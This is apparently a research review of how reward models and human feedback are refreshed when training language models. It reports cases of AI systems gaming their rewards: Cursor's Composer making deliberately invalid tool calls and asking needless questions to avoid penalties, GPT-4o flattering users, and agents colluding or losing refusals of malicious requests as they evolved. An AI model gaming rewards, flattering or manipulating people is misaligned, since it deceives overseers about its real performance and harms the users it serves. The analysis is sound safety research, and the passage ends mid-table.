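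Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. It acts through tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Failed attempts earned a negative reward, but Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer therefore began avoiding the penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

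In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question avoided a possible penalty. Some questions are useful, but the reward function didn't discourage asking too many, and the rate of editing started to fall sharply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilized.

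The reactions behind both exploits were recent, but Cursor converted them into rewards using rules that stayed fixed until someone changed them. A product can therefore constantly receive new feedback and still train on a partly frozen reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be exposed in real use than in simulation, because customers trying to get work done will react badly to it, so each exploit works like a bug report. This is plausible for failures that customers notice and the reward penalizes. It is less convincing for the clarifying questions, which the company discovered by monitoring the edit rate.

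A controlled experiment supports repairing rewards during training. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, trained coding agents on rewards from automatic tests, some of which had loopholes. When their system detected an exploit, it patched the test and checked that the patch still accepted valid solutions. Over 20 experiments, this reduced reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06% and raised the share of new problems that an agent solved in at least one of eight attempts from 21.7% to 46.7%. Repairs made before training were less effective, because some loopholes appeared only as the agent improved. A program can often detect cheating on a test, but it is much harder to write one that detects an unnecessary question.

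### The missing frozen control group

Cursor's A/B test shows that one version did better than another on a few measures. Measuring the effect of continued learning over several months would require keeping a random group of users on a frozen version while everyone else received updates. Testing whether the feedback has to be fresh would require another group whose version trained for just as long, but only on old feedback. Cursor's post reports neither comparison.

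Without a frozen group, a before-and-after comparison mixes the model's progress with other changes to the product, changes in who uses it, and users' growing skill at writing requests. Adding up the gains from successive A/B tests overstates progress if the company releases only the versions that look better. Suppose it tests 40 new versions that are all exactly as good as the original, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 1%. About 20 versions will look better by chance, with an average measured gain of 0.8%. If the company releases those versions, the measured gains add up to about 16%, although nothing has improved.

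The share of edits that users keep can also rise because the assistant attempts fewer hard requests, and a control group would not fix that. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard, and users keep 90% of the edits for easy requests and 50% for hard ones, or 82% overall. If the assistant asks a question instead of attempting the hard requests, that share rises to 90%, although the assistant has done less work. Cursor does not say whether it ran its A/B test before or after it fixed the clarifying questions, so the rise it reports could partly reflect this effect.

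### Users' approval as a reward

Meta tested a reward based on users' reactions against a control group without it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, which users did for only about 0.1% of responses. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave this reward relative to rewards for helpfulness and safety.

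| Version | Weight of Love reward | Change in Love reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Both versions with the Love reward scored worse than the baseline on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further as the reward's weight increased. Too much optimization produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate farewells with hearts.

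Before this training, the reward model's average scores for ten earlier models had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions during A/B tests. But none of those models had trained directly on the Love reward, so the correlation did not show that the reward model's predictions would stay accurate under optimization. Meta's control group isolates the effect of adding this reward, but it does not show whether newer reactions would have prevented the farewells.

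OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

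Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. It completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when A/B results are good.

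OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the thumbs reward removed, so we don't know how much that reward contributed. Meta's experiment makes the explanation more plausible, because adding a reward for approval was enough to lower the other scores.

Outdated feedback is an unlikely cause of the sycophancy, since the ratings came from ChatGPT's own users. More ratings of the same kind could have made it worse. The contrast with Cursor suggests that fresh feedback helps most when users can find out whether a response was good. A programmer may discover within an hour that an edit doesn't work, but someone who receives flattering advice about a personal decision may rate it highly and never learn that it was bad.

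### Agents that change themselves

Some agents update themselves without any human judgement. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that updates its stored state from experience while running, in ways that can affect later tasks. An agent might save strategies in memory, write new tools, rearrange its workflow or retrain its own weights. Automatic tests or other models usually check whether an update helped.

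In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety of several such agents before and after they changed. The first two rows below show results on *RedCode-Gen*, a test made up of requests for malicious code. The figures in the last row come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
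|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow of a coding system | malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Weights of a computer-use agent | unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |

The first agent used a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model whose weights never changed. Over three rounds of ordinary software problems, it summarized useful strategies, which the researchers then added to its prompt. The rate at which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought its refusal rate back up, but only to 66.9%.

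The workflow had evolved to generate three solutions and combine them. The combining step favored detailed solutions, so it could select a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

The agents' objective, solving programming problems, was as good at the end as at the beginning, but it had never included refusing malicious requests. Developers had earlier trained the models to refuse such requests, but nothing in the later feedback maintained that behaviour. This is closer to the incomplete objectives that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse than to a reward model that has become less accurate. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that safety training is superficial, that agents trust their past experience too much, and that repeated success makes them focus on completing tasks.

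One of their simulations does show reward hacking. A customer-service agent behaved safely for about 60 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its behaviour on test requests suddenly deteriorated. The ratings were new, so this resembles the GPT-4o case more than a stale reward.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report a decline that came from unrepresentative experience. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to use a coding tool for mathematics, then froze its weights and added a history of earlier problems and rewards to its prompt. The table shows the model's results on hard problems with no history and with a history of five easy problems.

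| Model | Tool use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no extra training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen trained with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen trained with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The reward did not encourage the models to skip the tool on hard problems. It subtracted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it, and it added 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool was therefore worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem or 42 percentage points on an easy one. The models had good reason to skip the tool on easy problems, but they wrongly carried the habit over to hard ones. A more varied history might have prevented this, but a new reward model would not have.

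Han, Xiong and colleagues also tested groups of eight agents that could collude for a higher payoff. When success required four colluders, training with GRPO lowered the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%. Collusion rose again over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, as agents saw it succeed. When six or eight were needed, early failures reduced it, often to almost zero. In a separate bargaining game, agents trained to keep to their roles did so consistently for six rounds. Experience after release can therefore weaken or strengthen trained behaviour, depending on which behaviour is rewarded.

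### Comparisons with agents that do not change

Some studies of self-evolving agents include a comparison with a frozen version of the agent, which company reports lack. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave personal assistants a series of ordinary tasks and then tested their safety. Each assistant had a twin that could not update itself. The evolving assistants completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins, but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the twins failed none.

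The second comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers searched for tests that the evolving assistant would fail and its twin would pass, so the twins' perfect record is largely a product of the search. Across all the candidate tests, the evolving assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). This difference is still clear, although the search may have inflated it too. The assistants received feedback on whether they had completed a task but never on whether they had done so safely. In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive information only on request, when it should have done so by default.

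Systems can update themselves without becoming less safe. In *SafeCoEvo* (2026), the system learned to improve safety, among other things. On one benchmark, the continually updated version scored 3.6% lower than a static version on a measure of risk and completed slightly more tasks. Vetting updates also helps. *DoppelVet* (2026) let agents update themselves ten times. Without checks, agents accepted at least one harmful update in 47% of runs and became less safe at some point in 30%, although they were less safe at the end in only 8%. With a method that vets each proposed update by comparison instead of judging it alone, harmful updates occurred in 0.9% of runs, and the agents still accepted about 90% of the safe updates.

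*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found a less favourable trade-off. Its safeguards reduced harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but rejected 16.5% of real improvements. The tests used to accept or reject updates agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Average performance could rise while a few agents became much worse, so a company that tracked only the average could miss the failures.

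## When people's preferences or the environment change

A released policy can become outdated even if its weights never change, because the target it was trained for can shift. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert notes that preferences drift both during and after labelling, which is a problem for developers who "collect a label, train on it later repeatedly". The size of the problem depends on how much people's judgements really change. A new batch of labels can differ from an old one because people changed their minds, but also because they answer inconsistently or because different people did the labelling.

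### Noise and changed minds

Suppose someone's opinion about a comparison never changes, but they click the wrong answer 10% of the time. Two of their answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time. This kind of noise causes as much disagreement between answers given an hour apart as between answers given a month apart, whereas a gradual change of opinion causes more disagreement as the gap grows.

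Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. This measure combines repeats within and between sessions, so it does not distinguish slips from changes of mind.

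The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, which is a sign of real change, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then trained a neural network on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants who were in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 who were in the more stable half on both. In three of four tests, the error for the less stable group also grew with the number of questions since training. That may be partly because the researchers chose this group in a way that selected the people whose choices shifted most between sessions.

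Some of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue, which a developer should ignore, or a more settled view, which a developer should take into account. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

Weak preferences are especially unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on choices marked "much better". If a developer's new labels mostly compare responses of similar quality, many of their differences from the old labels may be noise.

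### Raters who become harder to please

The largest measurement of changing standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

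| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Same pair, easy English prompts | 1.30 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

A changing pool of voters cannot explain the whole rise, because individual voters became stricter too. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards than earlier newcomers had. However, the site identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. The data also contain no prompt text, so prompts may have become harder in ways the researchers could not measure. They also cannot tell whether voters raised their standards or noticed more flaws.

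Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less. In 2024 the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend over the year. That is reassuring for reward models fitted to comparisons, because the fit depends only on the difference between two scores. But opposite changes in different pairs could have cancelled out in the average, and people's taste in qualities such as length or tone may still have changed.

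Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more vulnerable to changing standards, because each one judges a single response against the user's current standard. A developer who pools several years of these ratings mixes different standards, and an unchanged model will seem to get worse as users become stricter. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues took each of 18 models, estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it. The average apparent decline fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do the same by keeping a few frozen models in its evaluations.

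### Reward models under changed conditions

In Meta's monthly tests, reward models did poorly on later batches of labels, but probably not because preferences were changing rapidly. Nie and colleagues kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant, and a reward model fitted to all the labels through December was 1.7 points more accurate on September's static batch than the September model had been. If annotators had reversed their preferences, the new labels should have made the reward model fit the old ones less well, although a large reward model might also learn different preferences for batches that it can tell apart.

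Meta deliberately changed its standard at least once. After the twelfth version of its model overused emojis, staff adjusted the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. Any earlier labels that favoured emoji-filled responses no longer matched what the company wanted, even if the annotators had followed their instructions.

Conditions can also change while people's preferences stay the same. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested reward models that compare web projects using recordings of a program interacting with them. When the researchers replaced the program with a simpler one that followed fixed heuristics, a frozen reward model's agreement with the recorded preferences fell from 70.07% to 67.29%. A reward model trained on the simpler program's recordings improved from 67.95% to 68.85% when given recordings of the original program. New conditions can help a frozen reward model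 if they give it better evidence. The researchers call these results exploratory, and they tested only one model in each direction, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### Giving old labels less weight

If preferences have changed, a developer can keep the old labels but make them count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a version of direct preference optimization. They multiply each pair's loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

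$$\text{total loss} = \sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \times \text{loss}_i$$

T is the current period, $t_i$ is the period in which someone gave label i, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The newest labels, from period T − 1, have a weight of 1. If γ is 0.9, a label ten periods older has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and one 50 periods older has a weight of about 0.005.

Suppose people preferred response A for 80 periods and have preferred B for the latest 20, with equal numbers of labels in each period. A model fitted to all the labels equally would predict that people choose B 20% of the time. If labels are instead discounted by a factor of γ = 0.9 for each period of age, the latest 20 periods carry 88% of the total weight, and the model would predict B 88% of the time.

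Discounting old labels shrinks the effective dataset. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the labels together weigh no more than ten periods of new ones, however long the developer has been collecting them. If preferences never changed, most of the information lost this way was useful. For a simplified class of policies, Son and colleagues prove a guarantee that reflects this loss. With the total amount of drift held fixed, halving the guaranteed regret takes about 16 times as many labels, compared with four times under the usual guarantees for stable preferences.

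Their language-model tests used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and simulated all the preference changes. In one test, survey answers from the United States gradually blended into answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 periods. The discounted method ranked more than 60% of test pairs correctly by the final country's preferences, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. In other tests, the labels switched partway through from one reward model's to another's, or from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. The discounted method's lead reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and affected most of the labels. When preferences were stable, discounting did no visible harm.

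These tests probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. For the switch from helpfulness to safety, the researchers used the date of the switch to set γ so that earlier labels had less than 1% of the weight of the newest ones. A real developer would rarely know that date. The tests also measured how well the trained policy ranked pairs of responses, not the quality of the responses it wrote, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments better ranking did not lead to better responses.

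Discounting labels by age also reduces the weight of old labels that are still accurate, such as one ranking a correct proof above a faulty one. If the developer knows what changed, removing or relabelling only the affected comparisons would keep more useful information.

### When the system changes what people want

Discounting assumes that the latest preferences are the ones to follow, which is questionable if the system helped produce them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores -100 points by his current preferences, but it also makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each later one at 100 points. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the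 third, so a system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction over three or more steps will convert him.

Collecting new labels and refitting the reward model would not correct this, because Bob would now sincerely favour conspiracy theories and the model would accurately predict his choices. Discounting older labels would make matters worse by reducing the weight of what he said before the system influenced him. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may only record a person's wish to stay as they are.

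Their examples are invented, but experiments show that using AI can change what people choose. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They adjusted a Llama model's internal activations to make it friendlier or more distant, then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap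 was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings differed little between the versions, and the difference stayed stable over the month.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. People who used the friendly versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Because raters were assigned at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain these results.

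Two equally recent sets of new feedback could have different effects here, depending on what people were asked. New ratings of engagement would correct the exaggerated enthusiasm for friendliness that people showed in the first session. Labels based on whether people wanted to keep talking could favour friendliness even more, although people were enjoying it less.

### Eight objectives and their costs

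When a person's preferences can change, a developer has to decide whether to go by the person's judgement before the change, after it, or at each moment. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a serious drawback in each.

| Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those held at the end | ignores all earlier objections |
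| Those held at the start | can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Those people would have developed without the system | gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Those held at each moment, with influence on preferences forbidden | may leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | limits ability and still permits clickbait |
| One set that the developer considers correct | someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change people |
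| All that a person could come to have, none of which may be worse served than by inaction | inaction may be the only acceptable choice |

Existing methods don't fit these categories exactly. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that maximize clicks over time to the first row. They compare ordinary RLHF to the second row, because labellers judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them, as in the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Training a chatbot over long simulated conversations against a frozen reward model is closest to the third row.

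A system that plans only a short way ahead has fewer reasons to influence people, since converting Bob is not worthwhile within two steps. But it also favors clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and loses people's trust only later. A longer horizon would account for that lost trust but would also reward slow manipulation, so neither choice is safe in general.

### The case for a fixed objective

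People sometimes want their earlier preferences to override their later ones. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. An assistant that follows her latest preference would break the commitment she asked for, but one with a fixed objective would keep it. A fixed objective would also protect Bob, as long as the developer recorded his preferences before the system changed them.

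If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he gave his labels, a fixed objective would entrench those beliefs instead. A fixed objective can also harm people whose original wishes were genuine. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

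Some changes of mind also clearly deserve to count, because people make them after learning how the advice turned out. Over two weeks, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked eight people to evaluate an AI's responses immediately and again later, and found that the two sets of judgements differed. Eight people are too few to estimate how common such revisions are. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues for preference datasets that cover longer periods, because existing training methods use only people's immediate preferences.

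A developer can update the reward model while keeping the objective fixed. For example, the developer could ask people to judge the policy's latest responses by the original written standard, which would correct errors caused by policy drift without adopting every new preference. To check whether using the system had influenced people's judgement, the developer could also compare labels from regular users with labels from similar people who had never used it. A difference between the groups would not show whose judgement was better, but it would be a reason not to automatically treat the users' newest labels as a correction.

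## Which refresh schedules are defended, and on what grounds

Some developers collect human labels continuously during training, while others collect them in rounds more than a month apart. Nearly all of them justify their schedules by citing policy drift. Drift is a good reason to collect new labels at some point, but it doesn't determine how often, and few projects have tried more than one interval.

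### More labels early, fewer later

Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training, but at a falling rate. In Atari games they began with 500 labels on an untrained agent's play. After T steps of training, the labelling rate was then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

Christiano and colleagues collected human labels at a declining rate, which halved by 5 million steps and fell to one-eleventh of its starting value by 50 million. They wanted a good reward model from the start, because an agent that begins by following a bad one may never recover. They also wanted some labels left for the new situations the agent would reach later.

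After collecting 500 initial labels, Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula to spread another 6,300 over 50 million steps. About 1,800 of these fall in the first 5 million steps and only 250 in the last 5 million. They refitted the reward model every 100,000 steps throughout, so each refit had about 50 new labels at the beginning of training and 5 at the end.

This schedule provides the fewest labels when the agent is best able to find loopholes. Suppose an agent discovers an exploit in the last 5 million steps and spends 10% of its time using it. If labellers see random clips, the exploit will appear in about 48 of the last 250 comparisons, which is probably enough to correct the reward. An exploit that takes 0.1% of the agent's time would probably not appear.

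Ibarz and colleagues also cut the number of labels from 6,800 to 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In more than half of the games, agents did best with all 6,800, though Pong needed very few simulated labels. They still refitted the reward model every 100,000 steps, so these experiments tested how many labels the agents needed, not how often they needed them.

The runs with human labellers came closer to testing the effect of timing. People labelled clips about every six hours, during which the agent trained for about 1.2 million steps, whereas the simulated judge gave feedback every 100,000 steps. Results with human labels were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to labelling mistakes and people's attempts to steer the agent, not to the delay. But the labeller and the interval changed together, so either could explain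 the worse results.

Irregular labelling can also cause problems. Christiano and colleagues describe a robotics run in which a contractor strayed from the usual labelling schedule and the robot's progress became uneven. They suspect that labelling in bursts produces too many labels on a narrow range of behaviour.

Money was not the main constraint in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours of work, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing for a run cost about $25. Labels for language models cost far more. Lambert says a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries.

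### Weekly and monthly rounds

Language-model developers work in rounds partly because vendors deliver data weekly. In Lambert's example, the buyer uses the first weeks to refine the instructions, discards more of the early data than of the later data, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A buyer that isn't ready may have to keep collecting labels on responses from a model it no longer trusts, because the contract continues. Lambert also says the need for labels on the current model's responses is not well documented, although many technical reports are consistent with it.

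Meta collected labels weekly for its 2023 chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) says that a reward model's accuracy can "quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution", so Meta gathered labels on the latest versions of the chat model before each new round of training. The paper cites earlier work for this claim and does not report how quickly Meta's own reward models declined. Accuracy was still rising as Meta added labels, so the later reward models may have improved partly because they had more data.

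Meta collected labels weekly but updated the policy less often. It gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in what Lambert counts as 14 stages, and it describes only five successive versions of the policy, an average of nearly three batches of labels per version.

Anthropic also updated its models roughly weekly for five weeks of its 2022 project. Its researchers had found that reward models were less reliable at high scores, where there were few labels. An optimized policy writes high-scoring responses, so its responses are convenient for collecting the missing labels. Optimization also makes a policy's responses less varied, which the researchers partly offset by having crowdworkers talk to several versions at once.

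Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the researchers trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense if the old labels are still accurate, because a reward model can still learn from a comparison of two old responses, while DPO directly adjusts the probabilities of responses that the policy may no longer write.

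The rounds also let Meta make the labelling tasks harder as the model improved. Annotators first judged single uses of a tool, then tool use within a conversation, and finally tasks that required several steps. If Meta had collected all its labels at the start, annotators would probably have had to choose between two failed attempts in many of the multi-step comparisons.

Nie and colleagues followed a slower schedule for Meta's chat characters, with 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. In late 2024 their batches of labels were 25, 31 and 41 days apart. They want each round to change the policy enough to make progress, but not so much that the reward model becomes unreliable, so they aim for a new version that the reward model prefers to the old one about 60% of the time. This target limits how much the policy changes in a round, however many days the round takes.

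A monthly refresh interval has little support, because September's reward model did about as badly on October's labels as on December's. If drift caused most of the drop in performance, it did so within the first month, and a shorter interval might have helped.

A new round also needs new data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested repeated DPO with an updated reference policy but an unchanged dataset. The resulting policies won fewer comparisons on unfamiliar prompts than policies whose training responses the researchers also improved between rounds.

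### Updates every few hours

Cursor's coding assistant has a five-hour refresh cycle, the shortest any of these companies reports. Jackson and colleagues defend it as a way to keep the data on-policy. They expect older data to make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimization.

The company needs about five hours to collect interactions, calculate an update, evaluate it and release it, so the five-hour interval is closer to a technical minimum than to the best of several options. Noise also limits how short the cycle can be, because the training signal is weak and each update needs a large batch. Halving the interval would halve the interactions behind each update and increase the random error by about 40%.

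The best refresh interval may become longer. Users now typically react within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours before anyone checks the result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, since the user will judge a finished task. If a task takes six hours and a new version appears every five hours, the version that started the task will have been replaced by the time the user responds.

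Frequent releases also give a company more chances to release a bad update. Suppose one update in 200 is harmful but passes every check. A company that releases weekly would release a harmful update about once every four years, and one that releases every five hours would do so about once every six weeks. But the company with the faster schedule could correct the mistake within hours.

### Using a reward model for less time

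A developer can also limit the damage from a frozen reward model by using it only briefly, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, with automatic checks of accuracy and format and no learned reward model. R1 had a reinforcement-learning stage with automatic checks, then a final stage that added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. When the researchers used their helpfulness reward model, the policy earned high scores while its performance on complex reasoning fell. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) suggests that preference rewards could be added only because earlier stages had firmly established the model's reasoning ability.

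The work of refreshing a reward model also influenced DeepSeek's choices. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, notes that the team abandoned learned rewards for individual reasoning steps partly because such rewards invite hacking and partly because they need a process for retraining the reward model.

Meta also limited how long it trained Llama 2 against one reward model, although it was collecting new labels. It stopped PPO training after 200 to 400 updates, depending on results on held-out prompts. Each update used 512 responses, so a policy trained on roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses against one reward model. For the largest model this took 18 to 37 hours, so waiting for labels probably took longer than training. Stopping based on held-out prompts prevents over-optimization only if something other than the training reward model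 evaluates the responses.

A short final stage works well for a model like R1, which learns most of its skills from automatic checks. It is less suitable for a chatbot whose quality depends mainly on human taste, because stopping early gives up any improvement that further optimization with better labels could have produced.

| Schedule | What starts a refresh | Reported size or cost | Stated reason | Evidence about timing |
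|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | continuous, at a falling rate | 5,500 labels for Atari; about $36 per 5,000 | good start, then adaptation | early labels alone did worse |
| Ibarz and colleagues | every 100,000 steps, with fewer labels each time | 6,800 labels | people can correct exploits | varied the number of labels, not the interval |
| Anthropic, 2022 | roughly weekly | 22,000 labels on later policies | too few labels at high scores | mixed labels beat old ones; one interval |
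| *Llama 2* | weekly batches, five policies | 1.4 million labels | accuracy falls on new responses | one interval |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | each of six rounds | not broken down by round | current data, harder tasks | one schedule |
| Nie and colleagues | batches 25–41 days apart | 15 versions in 16 months | keep each step within a reliable range | compared versions, not intervals |
| Jackson and colleagues | about every five hours | billions of tokens per cycle | keep data on-policy | compared versions, not intervals |
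| *DeepSeek-R1* | none; preference rewards only at the end | last 400 of 1,700 steps | longer use risks reward hacking | reasoning fell under a helpfulness reward |

### How many rounds the theory requires

Xiong and colleagues analyse a schedule much like Meta's, with T rounds of m labels each. In every round, the developer fits a reward model to all the labels so far and trains a main policy against that model. A second policy supplies the other response in each new comparison. If the original dataset is varied enough, the second policy can be the reference policy. Otherwise, it should write responses whose quality relative to the main policy's is most uncertain, without moving too far from the main policy.

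They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response. The number of rounds then has to satisfy

$$T \ge d \log T$$

This gives about 36 rounds for 10 features and 650 for 100, ignoring the trivial solution of one round. In each round, the developer learns about the directions in which the reward is still uncertain, and a more complex reward has more of these directions.

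The desired accuracy affects the size of each round but not the number of rounds. Halving the permitted shortfall in penalized reward requires four times as many labels per round. The theorem guarantees only that at least one of the policies will be this good, so the developer still has to find it with a validation set.

These numbers are a poor guide for real projects. A large reward model scores an internal representation with thousands of features, for which the formula gives tens of thousands of rounds, whereas Meta used five or six. The theorem gives a sufficient number of rounds, and far fewer may be enough. It also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly. Under that assumption, new labels reduce uncertainty but never have to correct the kind of error that makes the best reward model depend on the current policy.

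### When repeated retraining settles

A different theory deals with models that change their own data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study a developer who repeatedly releases a model, collects the data that result, and fits the next model to those data. They prove that the models converge to a stable point if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, and β measures how sensitive the fitting objective's gradient is to changes in the data or the model. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The objective's minimum curvature is γ, so a large γ means the data determine the best model precisely. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most this ratio. If the ratio is 0.75, at most 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of the initial distance remains after four rounds.

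A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might fit its own data even better. The answer-length example, where value peaks at 200 words and the reward model can represent only straight lines, shows how large the difference can be. The starting lengths follow the same bell curve as before, with an average of 100 words. In each round, the developer fits a line to the latest policy's answers alone and retrains the starting policy with a KL penalty.

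With a penalty weight of 0.24, successive policies average 175, 119, 161 and 129 words, converging on 143 as each round shrinks the distance by a quarter. But 143 words is worse than the 175 reached with the first reward model, so a developer who never refreshed would have done better in this case. With a penalty weight of 0.18, the average alternates between 200 and 100 words forever, and below 0.18 the swings grow.

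Other changes to the schedule would solve this problem, but more frequent refreshes would not. The table uses a penalty weight of 0.18 and equal numbers of labels in each round.

| Labels used | Where training starts | Average length in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
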